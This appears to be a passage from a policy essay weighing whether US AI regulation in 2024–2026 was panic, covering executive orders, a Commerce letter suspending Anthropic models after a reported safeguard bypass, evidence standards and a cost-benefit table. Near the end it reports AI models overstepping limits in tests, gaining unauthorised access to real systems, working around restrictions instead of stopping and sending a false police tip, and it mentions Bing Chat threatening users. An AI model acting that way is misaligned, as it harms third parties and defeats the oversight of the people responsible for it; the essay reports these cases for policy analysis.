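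The order was broad. It gave more than twenty federal agencies tasks with deadlines of 30 to 365 days, according to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*. The tasks covered civil rights, visas, workers and the government's own software, among other things. Most of the order told officials what to do, so it was not overbroad in the sense of burdening people who pose no danger. The administration seems to have put its whole AI programme into one document. Akin Gump points out that the last deadlines fell just before the 2024 election, which suggests that politics influenced the timetable.

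The order also had practical effects. According to a White House fact sheet from the order's first anniversary, archived by the American Presidency Project, agencies had used the Defense Production Act to make the leading developers hand over safety test results. The White House was assessing its own work, but a later government could at least check this claim.

Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office, as the Republicans' 2024 platform had promised. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble tasks in the one he had revoked.

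### Fear of losing a race

Politicians can also panic about falling behind. In the late 1950s American politicians demanded more missiles to catch up with the Soviet Union, though the United States was ahead. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws rests on a similar worry about China. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, opens by linking American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones.

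The December order was not especially hasty, since Congress had already debated the idea. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and supporters of the ban tried again that autumn. Critics can reasonably complain that Trump went around the legislature after it declined to act. The evidence for the order was also thin. Supporters could point to hundreds of state bills, but had little to show that the few that became law had slowed down any American laboratory. People who demand measurements before the government regulates AI should also demand them before it blocks state regulation.

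The same fear had a much more sudden effect in May 2026, when it stopped Trump from signing an order.

### From Mythos to the order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 alarmed officials more than the public. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and at first gave it only to vetted organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams write in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with the heads of large financial firms.

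Within a month, the White House, which had spent a year dismantling Biden's AI policy, was considering vetting new models. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that on 6 May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, talked of releasing models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". That would have been far stricter than anything in SB 1047.

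Mythos made testing AI models urgent, but officials did not have to invent the idea in a hurry. One source told Axios that, before Mythos set off a "cybersecurity panic", officials had started on a plan for testing the models that government agencies use (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was also already testing some companies' models before release.

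By 20 May the White House had a finished draft and was inviting chief executives to watch Trump sign it the next day. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already on their way (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

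Officials had spent weeks on the draft, and a few phone calls undid it in a morning. Critics would have called it panic if a president had adopted a safety rule that way.

There was a practical objection, though, to the draft, which would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, of the think tank the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if all the companies had taken part, the government would have had about six models under review at any time. A 30-day limit reduces that to two, and the 14 days that some in the industry wanted would reduce it to about one.

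Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, with the limit set at 30 days. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as otherwise "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a scheme through which a company could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model" and, if so, give the government early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. The order expressly ruled out interpreting any of this as a licensing requirement.

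This definition avoids the fault that Governor Newsom found in SB 1047, because it depends on what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it. But the test is secret, so a company can't apply it itself and has to ask whether its model meets the definition.

The June order shows few signs of panic. It came about two months after the announcement that prompted it, several agencies had worked on it, and industry had, if anything, too much say. It doesn't burden companies too broadly, because participation is voluntary. The more serious charge is that it is symbolic. Mehta and Williams point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models, so the scheme might change little. But the other half of the order directed agencies to strengthen the government's own computer systems, mostly within 30 days, which is a sensible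 response to a model that is good at hacking.

Trump also had conservative support for going further. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reports that Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to urge him to sign the order and to ask for more oversight of frontier models. A president driven by public alarm would probably have added some of that oversight.

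On 26 May, while the order was still on hold, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that without a considered process, regulation would be "indiscriminate and panicked later". Such regulation came 17 days after their warning.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to make it safe for general use. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners. The following account draws mainly on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). All times are Washington time.

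| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, tells Bessent that Amazon researchers have found a way around some of Fable's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | A letter arrives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic has switched off both models for all users |
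| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. American export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered immigrants in California and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everybody, although the letter had not ordered a shutdown.

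Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

The two sides disagree about how much warning there was. Anthropic's side says that the 1 pm call came without notice or details, and that the government had approved Fable's release. Officials say they had spent hours that day asking the company to cooperate. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the issue. Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and each favors the side that gave it.

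### How the letter scores

The letter was hasty even for an executive measure. It arrived roughly a day after Jassy's call. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed it, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said that the rules did not require them to, which is true of letters of this type. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department normally uses such letters to stop sales to particular buyers, many of them Chinese chip firms. Skipping review is much harder to defend when a letter cuts off hundreds of millions of customers instead of one suspicious buyer.

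The government never published its reasons. Bloomberg saw Lutnick's letter to Anthropic and found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that Lutnick cited a risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern using the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both accounts can be right, because Lutnick could have named the kind of risk that export law requires without giving supporting facts. Secrecy about a security weakness is often sensible, but it doesn't explain why officials gave so little detail to the company that had to fix it.

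It is harder to say how thin the evidence was. Kessler insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, and the official quoted by Axios said the government had run its own tests. Nobody outside the government has seen those tests, and if they began after Jassy's call, they can't have lasted long. But the NSA had been using Mythos and already knew what the underlying model could do.

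Anthropic's evidence is public, but the company is an interested party and was preparing to sell shares. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reports that many weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. If so, the weakness gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who called the government's reaction "way out of line" with it. More than 80 security experts and executives signed a letter supporting the company's position.

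The government's best defense is that the speed of the result mattered more than the result itself. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, then released it with safeguards that researchers at one company partly bypassed within two days. An official could reasonably wonder what a foreign intelligence service would manage in a month. That is a reason to examine the safeguards closely. Whether it justified acting before anyone had finished examining them depends on how much harm a few days of access could do, which the government has never said.

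The clearest sign of panic is how broad the letter was. Lutnick's stated worry was military intelligence in hostile countries, and Anthropic already barred users in China. But the letter also covered British hospitals, Canadian lawyers and Anthropic's own engineers. In practice it covered Americans too, and even the NSA lost access to the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*.

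The letter also covered Mythos 5, although the weakness Amazon reported was in Fable's safeguards. Mythos 5 had few such safeguards because only vetted organisations could use it. Including it makes sense only if officials were also worried about who those organisations were.

The letter's legal basis was weaker than that of Biden's reporting rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department control remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

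The letter was more than symbolic, since many people lost access, but its effect on the danger is less certain. Under pressure from the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also refuses more harmless requests. It improves one model's safeguards, but the improvement is small if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

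The withdrawal after 18 days is the hardest mark of panic to interpret. It could mean that officials realised they had overreacted, or that the letter worked because they wanted a fix and got one. Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort, and Sacks said within days that Anthropic should be able to resolve the issue easily, so they seem to have meant the controls to be temporary. Someone using the checklist mechanically would count the end of an emergency measure against it, even though measures that never end deserve more suspicion.

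### Concern, misunderstanding or politics?

The case that the government had a real security concern is stronger than it looked on 12 June. At least five companies besides Amazon had called officials about the model. When Anthropic's engineers came to Washington and argued that they had already fixed the problem, CAISI and the NSA tested the changes and asked for more, according to the official quoted by Axios. Anthropic was also not the only company the government pressed. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Amazon, whose call started the episode, had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to damage it.

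This is hard to reconcile with what officials did before the launch. Anthropic says it worked with the government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards and warned publicly that no safeguard would stop every attempt. Officials who found that unacceptable could have objected before 9 June. The think tank CEPA likewise objects that the government reviewed and cleared a model, then disabled it within a day of a company's complaint.

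Anthropic described the episode that night as a "misunderstanding", and that explanation has some merit. The industry had no agreed scale for how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. Anthropic distinguishes a narrow weakness, which unlocks a single behaviour, from a universal one, which unlocks a whole range of dangerous abilities. A Treasury secretary hearing about a weakness by phone may not see the difference. The company has since proposed a scale that takes account of how much a weakness adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. But a misunderstanding explains only what happened on the Friday. Specialists from both sides had met in person by Monday, and the controls lasted another fifteen days.

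Many observers suspected that the June letter was revenge. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Sacks had accused it of "fear-mongering". Officials deny any connection. Yet Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), whose title quotes one of them, is mostly about hurt feelings. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that the answer might be a change of attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", which nobody would say about a weapon in the hands of Russian spies.

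A quarrel over Mythos probably explains more than the Pentagon dispute does. According to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan, Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations that would get access to the model, then later told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, had links to China. Anthropic cut that company off when asked, but the administration had already threatened export controls, and the NSA was pressing for them before Fable came out. This would explain why the administration chose export controls and why the letter covered Mythos 5.

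When officials turned to export controls on the Friday afternoon, they took up a remedy they had been considering for weeks, much as Kenneth Baker did with the ban on pit bulls. This complicates the charge of panic. However, they had considered the controls as a way to keep Mythos away from doubtful partners, and such a restriction was a poor fit for a public model with a flaw in its safeguards.

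Most likely, the officials were genuinely worried and already distrusted the company. Axios' sources described a blunt instrument "hastily deployed instead of a scalpel", but the government had no more precise tool. The voluntary scheme in the 2 June order was not due until 1 August, and even then it would have given officials no power to stop a release. The lack of a proper procedure made an overreaction much more likely, as Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted.

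Any fear was among officials and executives, while the public was using Fable. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Mythos had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours, and the remark did frighten people once social media users had removed its context. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traces how this happened over a weekend, but Lutnick had already sent his letter by then. The episode was therefore not a moral panic of the kind Cohen described, but it comes closer than any other federal action on AI to what Hunter and Brisbin call panic policy making, in which a few frightened officials choose a familiar remedy and hardly consider the alternatives.

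Anthropic's own warnings had helped to frighten officials. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that a company that describes its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that such warnings are partly advertising, but in this case they contributed to Anthropic losing almost three weeks of sales.

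### From private letters to an industry accord

The letter put pressure on companies to accept the voluntary review. Sacks and others in the industry had opposed the May draft because they feared that voluntary review would harden into licensing. Trump's signed order ruled out licensing, but ten days later his Commerce Department imposed a licence by other means. At the House hearing, Kessler said companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's route. Because he is in charge of export controls, companies will probably volunteer.

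Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies instead of open rules for all. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the department's policies before paying for more enforcement. Unusually for a regulated company, Anthropic was asking for the same thing as the legislators questioning its regulator. It wanted the government to be able to block dangerous releases, but under a statute and with published reasons.

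The next steps came in the autumn, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and Governor Newsom had signed his order in California. On 29 September 2026, the White House had a new order on AI and an accord with the industry, Nextgov/FCW reported. An accord is an improvement on what happened in June because it takes longer than a phone call, since companies have to agree to it, and because it deals with several companies at once. But like the scheme of 2 June, an accord lasts only as long as the parties are willing to keep it, and it leaves Congress out.

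Five days later Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Creating it restricts nobody, and it could give the government the settled procedure it lacked in June. Putting an intelligence chief in charge should bring in people who understand hacking, but it also makes the government more likely to keep its reasons for the next shutdown secret.

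## Does acting on thin evidence show panic when the danger may be severe?

Thin evidence does not by itself show that lawmakers panicked. If a harm would be severe enough, a small and uncertain chance of it can justify a modest precaution, though often not a burdensome one. The charge of panic also needs evidence, because anyone who calls a response disproportionate assumes they know roughly how big the danger is, and nobody knows that for the worst harms people fear from AI.

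### Proportionate to what?

In 1978 Stuart Hall and other British sociologists described the alarm about "mugging" in the early 1970s as a moral panic, partly because they thought the statistics did not show robbery getting dramatically worse. The criminologist P. A. J. Waddington answered in 1986 that they had confused the rate of growth with the number of extra crimes. In an invented example, a rise from 1,000 robberies to 1,200 and a rise from 2,000 to 2,400 are both 20%, but the second adds twice as many robberies. Waddington also objected that Hall's team had no standard for a proportionate reaction, so they could not tell a panic from a sober appraisal. Garland thinks careful research can often solve the measurement problem, but that people will still disagree about how much a given harm matters morally.

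In 2001 the sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued that moral panics were giving way to another kind of fear, such as the fear of nuclear power, where experts contradict each other and nobody can settle the matter. According to Cavanagh's *Taxonomies of anxiety* (2007), Ungar thought it made no sense to call these fears exaggerated, because they concern the future and there are no facts yet to compare them with. Researchers can check a fear of robbery, by contrast, by counting robberies. People also tend to blame powerful institutions for these newer risks, rather than a weak group. AI fits this description much better than it fits Cohen's account of the Mods and Rockers.

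But fears about the future usually come with claims about the present. Cavanagh applied Ungar's distinction to British worries about the internet between 1995 and 2000 and found both kinds of fear mixed together. Newspapers treated the paedophile in the chatroom as a classic folk devil, but they also blamed internet companies and foreign governments.

Erich Goode, who helped write the five criteria for moral panics, expands on this point in *Moral panics and disproportionality* (2008). He argues that researchers can show disproportion when frightening claims turn out to be false, or when people ignore other dangers that are just as bad. His example is LSD in the 1960s. The media falsely reported that six young men on the drug had stared at the sun until they went blind. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a weak study that supposedly showed LSD damaging chromosomes, and the news spread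 nationwide. A careful refutation four years later got far less attention. Alcohol, which certainly harms unborn children, caused much less outrage.

Goode also points out that some critics contradict themselves. They say that nobody can measure whether the concern about LSD was proportionate to the threat, but they also call the concern a reasonable response, which they could not know without measuring it.

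Some of Goode's other clues are weaker. He is suspicious when people use words such as "epidemic" and "plague", but those words also describe real epidemics. Proving exaggeration also doesn't rule out a real danger. Critcher reports that Cohen himself insisted that a problem can be real even if the reaction to it is wildly overdone.

Critics can use Goode's method to catch some exaggeration about AI, but not to settle the main question. They could go through the record of a hearing, check the claims about what models had already done, and count those that contradicted data available that day. But the claim that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2040 is a forecast, as is the claim that the chance is practically zero, and no data contradicts either.

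### How much evidence should a law need?

A similar dispute broke out over AI policy in September 2024, while SB 1047 was awaiting Governor Newsom's decision. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that "highly committal policy" should require strong evidence of the risks. They wanted research on marginal risk, which is the danger an AI model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also pointed out that the compute thresholds in Biden's order and the EU AI Act had no solid evidence behind them. They supported more transparency and thought a register of capable models might help, but left most of the details to further study. Newsom vetoed the bill five days after the paper appeared, partly on the grounds that it lacked an empirical basis.

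Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence is self-defeating because it delays even the rules that would produce evidence. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule.

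Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for process rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the fifteen, and the United States fully met one.

The line between process and substance is not always clear. An outside audit is a process rule, but if a company can't release its model until the auditor is satisfied, the audit works like a licence. SB 1047 contained both kinds of rule. It required safety protocols and incident reports, but it also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Someone who accepted everything Bommasani and colleagues said about evidence could have opposed the bar on release and still supported the reporting requirement.

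Casper and colleagues also distrust the existing evidence because of who produces it. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outside researchers learned little from it. Companies also have legal reasons to keep quiet, because a written note about a danger can help the other side in a lawsuit. Casper and colleagues quote a legal website's warning to companies about engineers' emails for this reason.

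University research is not fully independent of the industry either. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* gives 2020 figures for a handful of prestigious universities, where 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. Because one old grant counts the same as a recent salary, the figures show that these ties are common but not how much they bias the results.

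Casper and colleagues found such ties in the paper they were answering. Five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta and the founders of several AI companies, had unlisted business interests, which they should have disclosed. But Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is not one of the five, makes a similar argument in *AI Snake Oil*, his book with Sayash Kapoor, so the case for a high standard doesn't depend on those interests.

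*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* compares the debate over AI regulation with earlier ones over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In each of those cases, companies promoted biased science and said that nobody knew enough to act. Casper and colleagues print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess their sources. One is from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about SB 1047. The quotations do sound alike, but this doesn't show that the 2024 letter was wrong, because a good argument for waiting would sound much the same as a bad one.

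Casper and colleagues also repeat Grady and Castro's mistake in reverse by listing only dangers that proved real, which cannot show how often new alarms prove justified. Tobacco is a particularly doubtful parallel. After the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, the industry was denying existing evidence. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence that an AI model could cause mass casualties. AI Frontiers, which favours the comparison, concedes that it also differs because some leading figures in AI draw attention to the risks themselves.

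The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions and broke apart after its tenth launch, in 1986. If every flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, there would still be a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. A short run without accidents is therefore weak evidence of safety, whether for a shuttle or a new kind of AI model. However, engineers had warned about the rocket's seals the night before the launch and managers overruled them, so *Challenger* is also a case of people ignoring the evidence they had.

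The two sides have since moved closer. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* describes a 2025 article in *Science* in which Bommasani and a larger group say they want governments to help researchers reach a consensus on the risks. They also recommend requiring major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, which is much of what Casper and colleagues had asked for.

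### The evidence dilemma

Both sides face the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, warns that early action may entrench ineffective measures, but also that evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

Lawmaking is slow as well. The EU's AI Act took 38 months to go from proposal to signature. If the computation used to train leading models doubles every six months, it grows about eightyfold in that time. Anything officials learned about AI models at the start would be about systems long out of date by the end.

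The only conclusive evidence that a catastrophe could happen would be the catastrophe itself. A 2024 article in Transformer made this point and recommended "if-then commitments" as a way to act without waiting for such evidence. A company or government decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model gains a certain ability. For example, if a model could stand in for an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get that advice and that terrorists could not steal the model. People who disagree about whether such a model will ever exist can still agree on what to do if it does. Bommasani and colleagues proposed much the same thing, a "blueprint" that matches possible developments to policy responses.

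If-then commitments work only if somebody tests for the dangerous ability and the safeguards follow quickly. Transformer predicted that companies under competitive pressure would ignore voluntary promises, and warned that a legislature that started work only after a model had the dangerous ability might need another 24 months. But it also argued that nobody yet knew enough to write particular commitments into law. As a compromise, it proposed requiring companies to write their own commitments and keep them. SB 53 takes roughly this approach, which has the drawback that a company can promise very little.

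AI researchers want more reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what researchers from around the world agree on, says governments could help greatly by getting frontier developers to report evidence. Researchers have an obvious interest in rules that give them data, but they also know best what data they lack.

### One danger and two rules

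A calculation with invented numbers shows why the cost of a rule matters as much as the evidence for it. Suppose legislators fear an AI disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. A reporting rule would cost $20 million and reduce the chance of disaster by a twentieth, because officials would catch a few problems early. A licensing rule would cost $2 billion, mostly by delaying useful products, and would halve the chance. The expected cost of each choice is the cost of the rule plus $100 billion times the remaining chance of disaster.

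| Chance of disaster with no rule | Expected cost with no rule | With the reporting rule | With the licensing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | $115 million | $2,050 million |
| 1% | $1,000 million | $970 million | $2,500 million |
| 10% | $10,000 million | $9,520 million | $7,000 million |

If the chance is 1%, for example, the reporting rule cuts it to 0.95%, which leaves $950 million of expected damage, and the rule itself costs $20 million. Doing nothing is cheapest when the chance is below 0.4%, reporting is cheapest between 0.4% and about 4.4%, and licensing is cheapest above that.

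Legislators who put the chance at 1% should therefore pass the reporting rule and reject the licensing rule, even though the evidence is the same for both. A colleague who puts it at 10% should vote for licensing. They disagree about how likely the danger is, but neither is necessarily panicking.

The reporting rule may be worth more than the table suggests, because the reports could show which row is correct. Suppose the 1% risk reflects a 90% chance that there is no danger and a 10% chance that the risk is 10%. If legislators learn from the reports in time which is true, they can introduce licensing only if it is needed. The expected cost is then $20 million for the reports plus a tenth of $7,000 million, or $720 million, compared with $970 million if they learn nothing. This calculation illustrates Casper and colleagues' argument. The argument fails if companies' reports are uninformative,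 or if the disaster happens before the legislature has acted on them.

The same calculation shows how fear can lead people astray. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of damage instead of $100 billion, licensing is better than doing nothing once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.04%, and nobody can estimate a chance that small. Anyone who imagines a big enough disaster can justify almost any rule, so legislators should question the assumed damage as hard as the probability.

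Lawmakers should also question whether the rule would work. If licensing reduced the chance of disaster by a hundredth instead of a half, it would waste money even if that chance were 10%. Lawmakers usually know least about how much a rule would reduce the risk, which was as true for pit bulls as it is for AI. Acting on thin evidence looks more like panic when they choose a costly rule without asking what it would achieve or whether a cheaper one would do.

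### What happened in 2026

In November 2026, Singer and colleagues wrote that once-hypothetical risks had become "serious, documented concerns", because AI models had exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

Several of these incidents happened during safety tests. On 30 July, no more than three weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release tests of their hacking abilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic then checked its recent internal tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*,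 it reports that models had used other configuration mistakes but had not compromised outside systems by doing so.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes what Claude did on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in July one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but nobody detected and reported the incident for two months, which the police called unacceptable. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

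These incidents resemble the feared disasters in how they began. A model did something its developer had not intended and affected systems outside the company, and in some cases nobody noticed for weeks. But the harm, such as a false police tip, was far less severe than the catastrophes that SB 1047 and SB 53 define.

Human error also played a large part. Anthropic's July incident required a badly configured test as well as a capable model, and more careful testing is a much cheaper remedy than a licensing system. Some of these incidents happened during the kind of pre-release testing that SB 1047 would have required, so a law that requires more testing without securing the tests could cause more incidents.

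The incidents should make people more confident that a developer can lose control of a capable model. They are much weaker evidence that losing control will kill large numbers of people. In the invented example, they might reasonably move a sceptical legislator from 0.1% towards 1%, where the reporting rule is worth having, but they don't come close to establishing 10%.

### Does hindsight vindicate a law?

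Supporters of SB 1047 can fairly say that some of what they warned about has begun to happen, but that doesn't show they reasoned well in 2024. Someone who bets their savings on rolling a six has made a bad bet even if they win. Likewise, a legislator who voted out of blind fear in 2024 still reasoned badly, even though an AI agent hacked a company two years later. Nor would a decade without a catastrophe prove that the bill's supporters had panicked, since something with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

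Frances Kelsey's decision to hold up thalidomide in 1960 was sound, even though nobody had yet linked the drug to birth defects. She thought the company's safety data were inadequate, and they would have been inadequate even if the drug had turned out to be harmless.

Hindsight can also make a past reaction look worse than it was. Garland reports that in early 2002 Goode, Jenkins and another expert on moral panics declined to call the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 a moral panic, although they agreed that the term fitted in most respects. Garland thinks they were mainly being tactful, but nobody then knew how likely further attacks were. Within about six years other scholars were describing the response as a gigantic moral panic. They may well have been right about particular policies, but they were writing after the fear had faded and knew much more about what came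 next than officials did in the autumn of 2001.

It is fairer to judge lawmakers by the evidence they had and how they used it than by what happened later. In 2024, METR made a modest case for checking more capable models, and its tests gave that case some support. The case would have been just as reasonable if 2026 had passed without incident. Vague warnings that something would go wrong deserve less credit, because something always goes wrong in a large industry.

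### Too little, too late

Cohen also studied the opposite of moral panic, which he called denial. As Garland summarises it, officials may say that nothing happened, that what happened is not what it looks like, or that it was not really so bad. Garland also notes that sociologists have no established term for a reaction of about the right size. A researcher who looks only for panics will miss cases where a government should have worried more.

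To show that a legislature did too little to prevent a disaster, a critic must establish, beyond the disaster itself, that officials had received a specific and credible warning, that they could have acted on it without undue burden, and that the remedy would probably have prevented the harm. Knowing why they didn't act would also help, because giving in to lobbying is worse than weighing the evidence and getting it wrong. The critic should also count the equally credible warnings of harms that never happened, since no government can act on every warning.

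Passing Senator Copeland's bill sooner might not have prevented any of the sulfanilamide deaths. The bill was already before Congress when they happened, but legislators added the crucial clause on new drugs only afterward.

The EU's slowness over nudifier apps is a better example of doing too little. It had been obvious for years who would be harmed and how, but the EU largely left the companies supplying the tools alone until the Grok scandal. A ban on suppliers would probably have prevented some of the harm, because xAI is a large company that regulators can identify and fine.

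The clearest failure in regulating frontier AI so far is a small one. SB 53 probably did not require companies to report most of the containment failures of 2026, even though incident reporting is among the least burdensome rules available and Casper and colleagues had recommended it early in 2025. No disaster followed, but if an AI agent later does serious damage through a weakness that another company had found and not disclosed, there will be a strong case that legislators did too little.

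The EU's decision to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 could be another such error. It would be one if, in the meantime, hiring software rejected qualified applicants because of their sex or ethnicity and the postponed data checks would have caught the problem. Legislators already know of this risk, because the Act lists hiring as a high-risk use.
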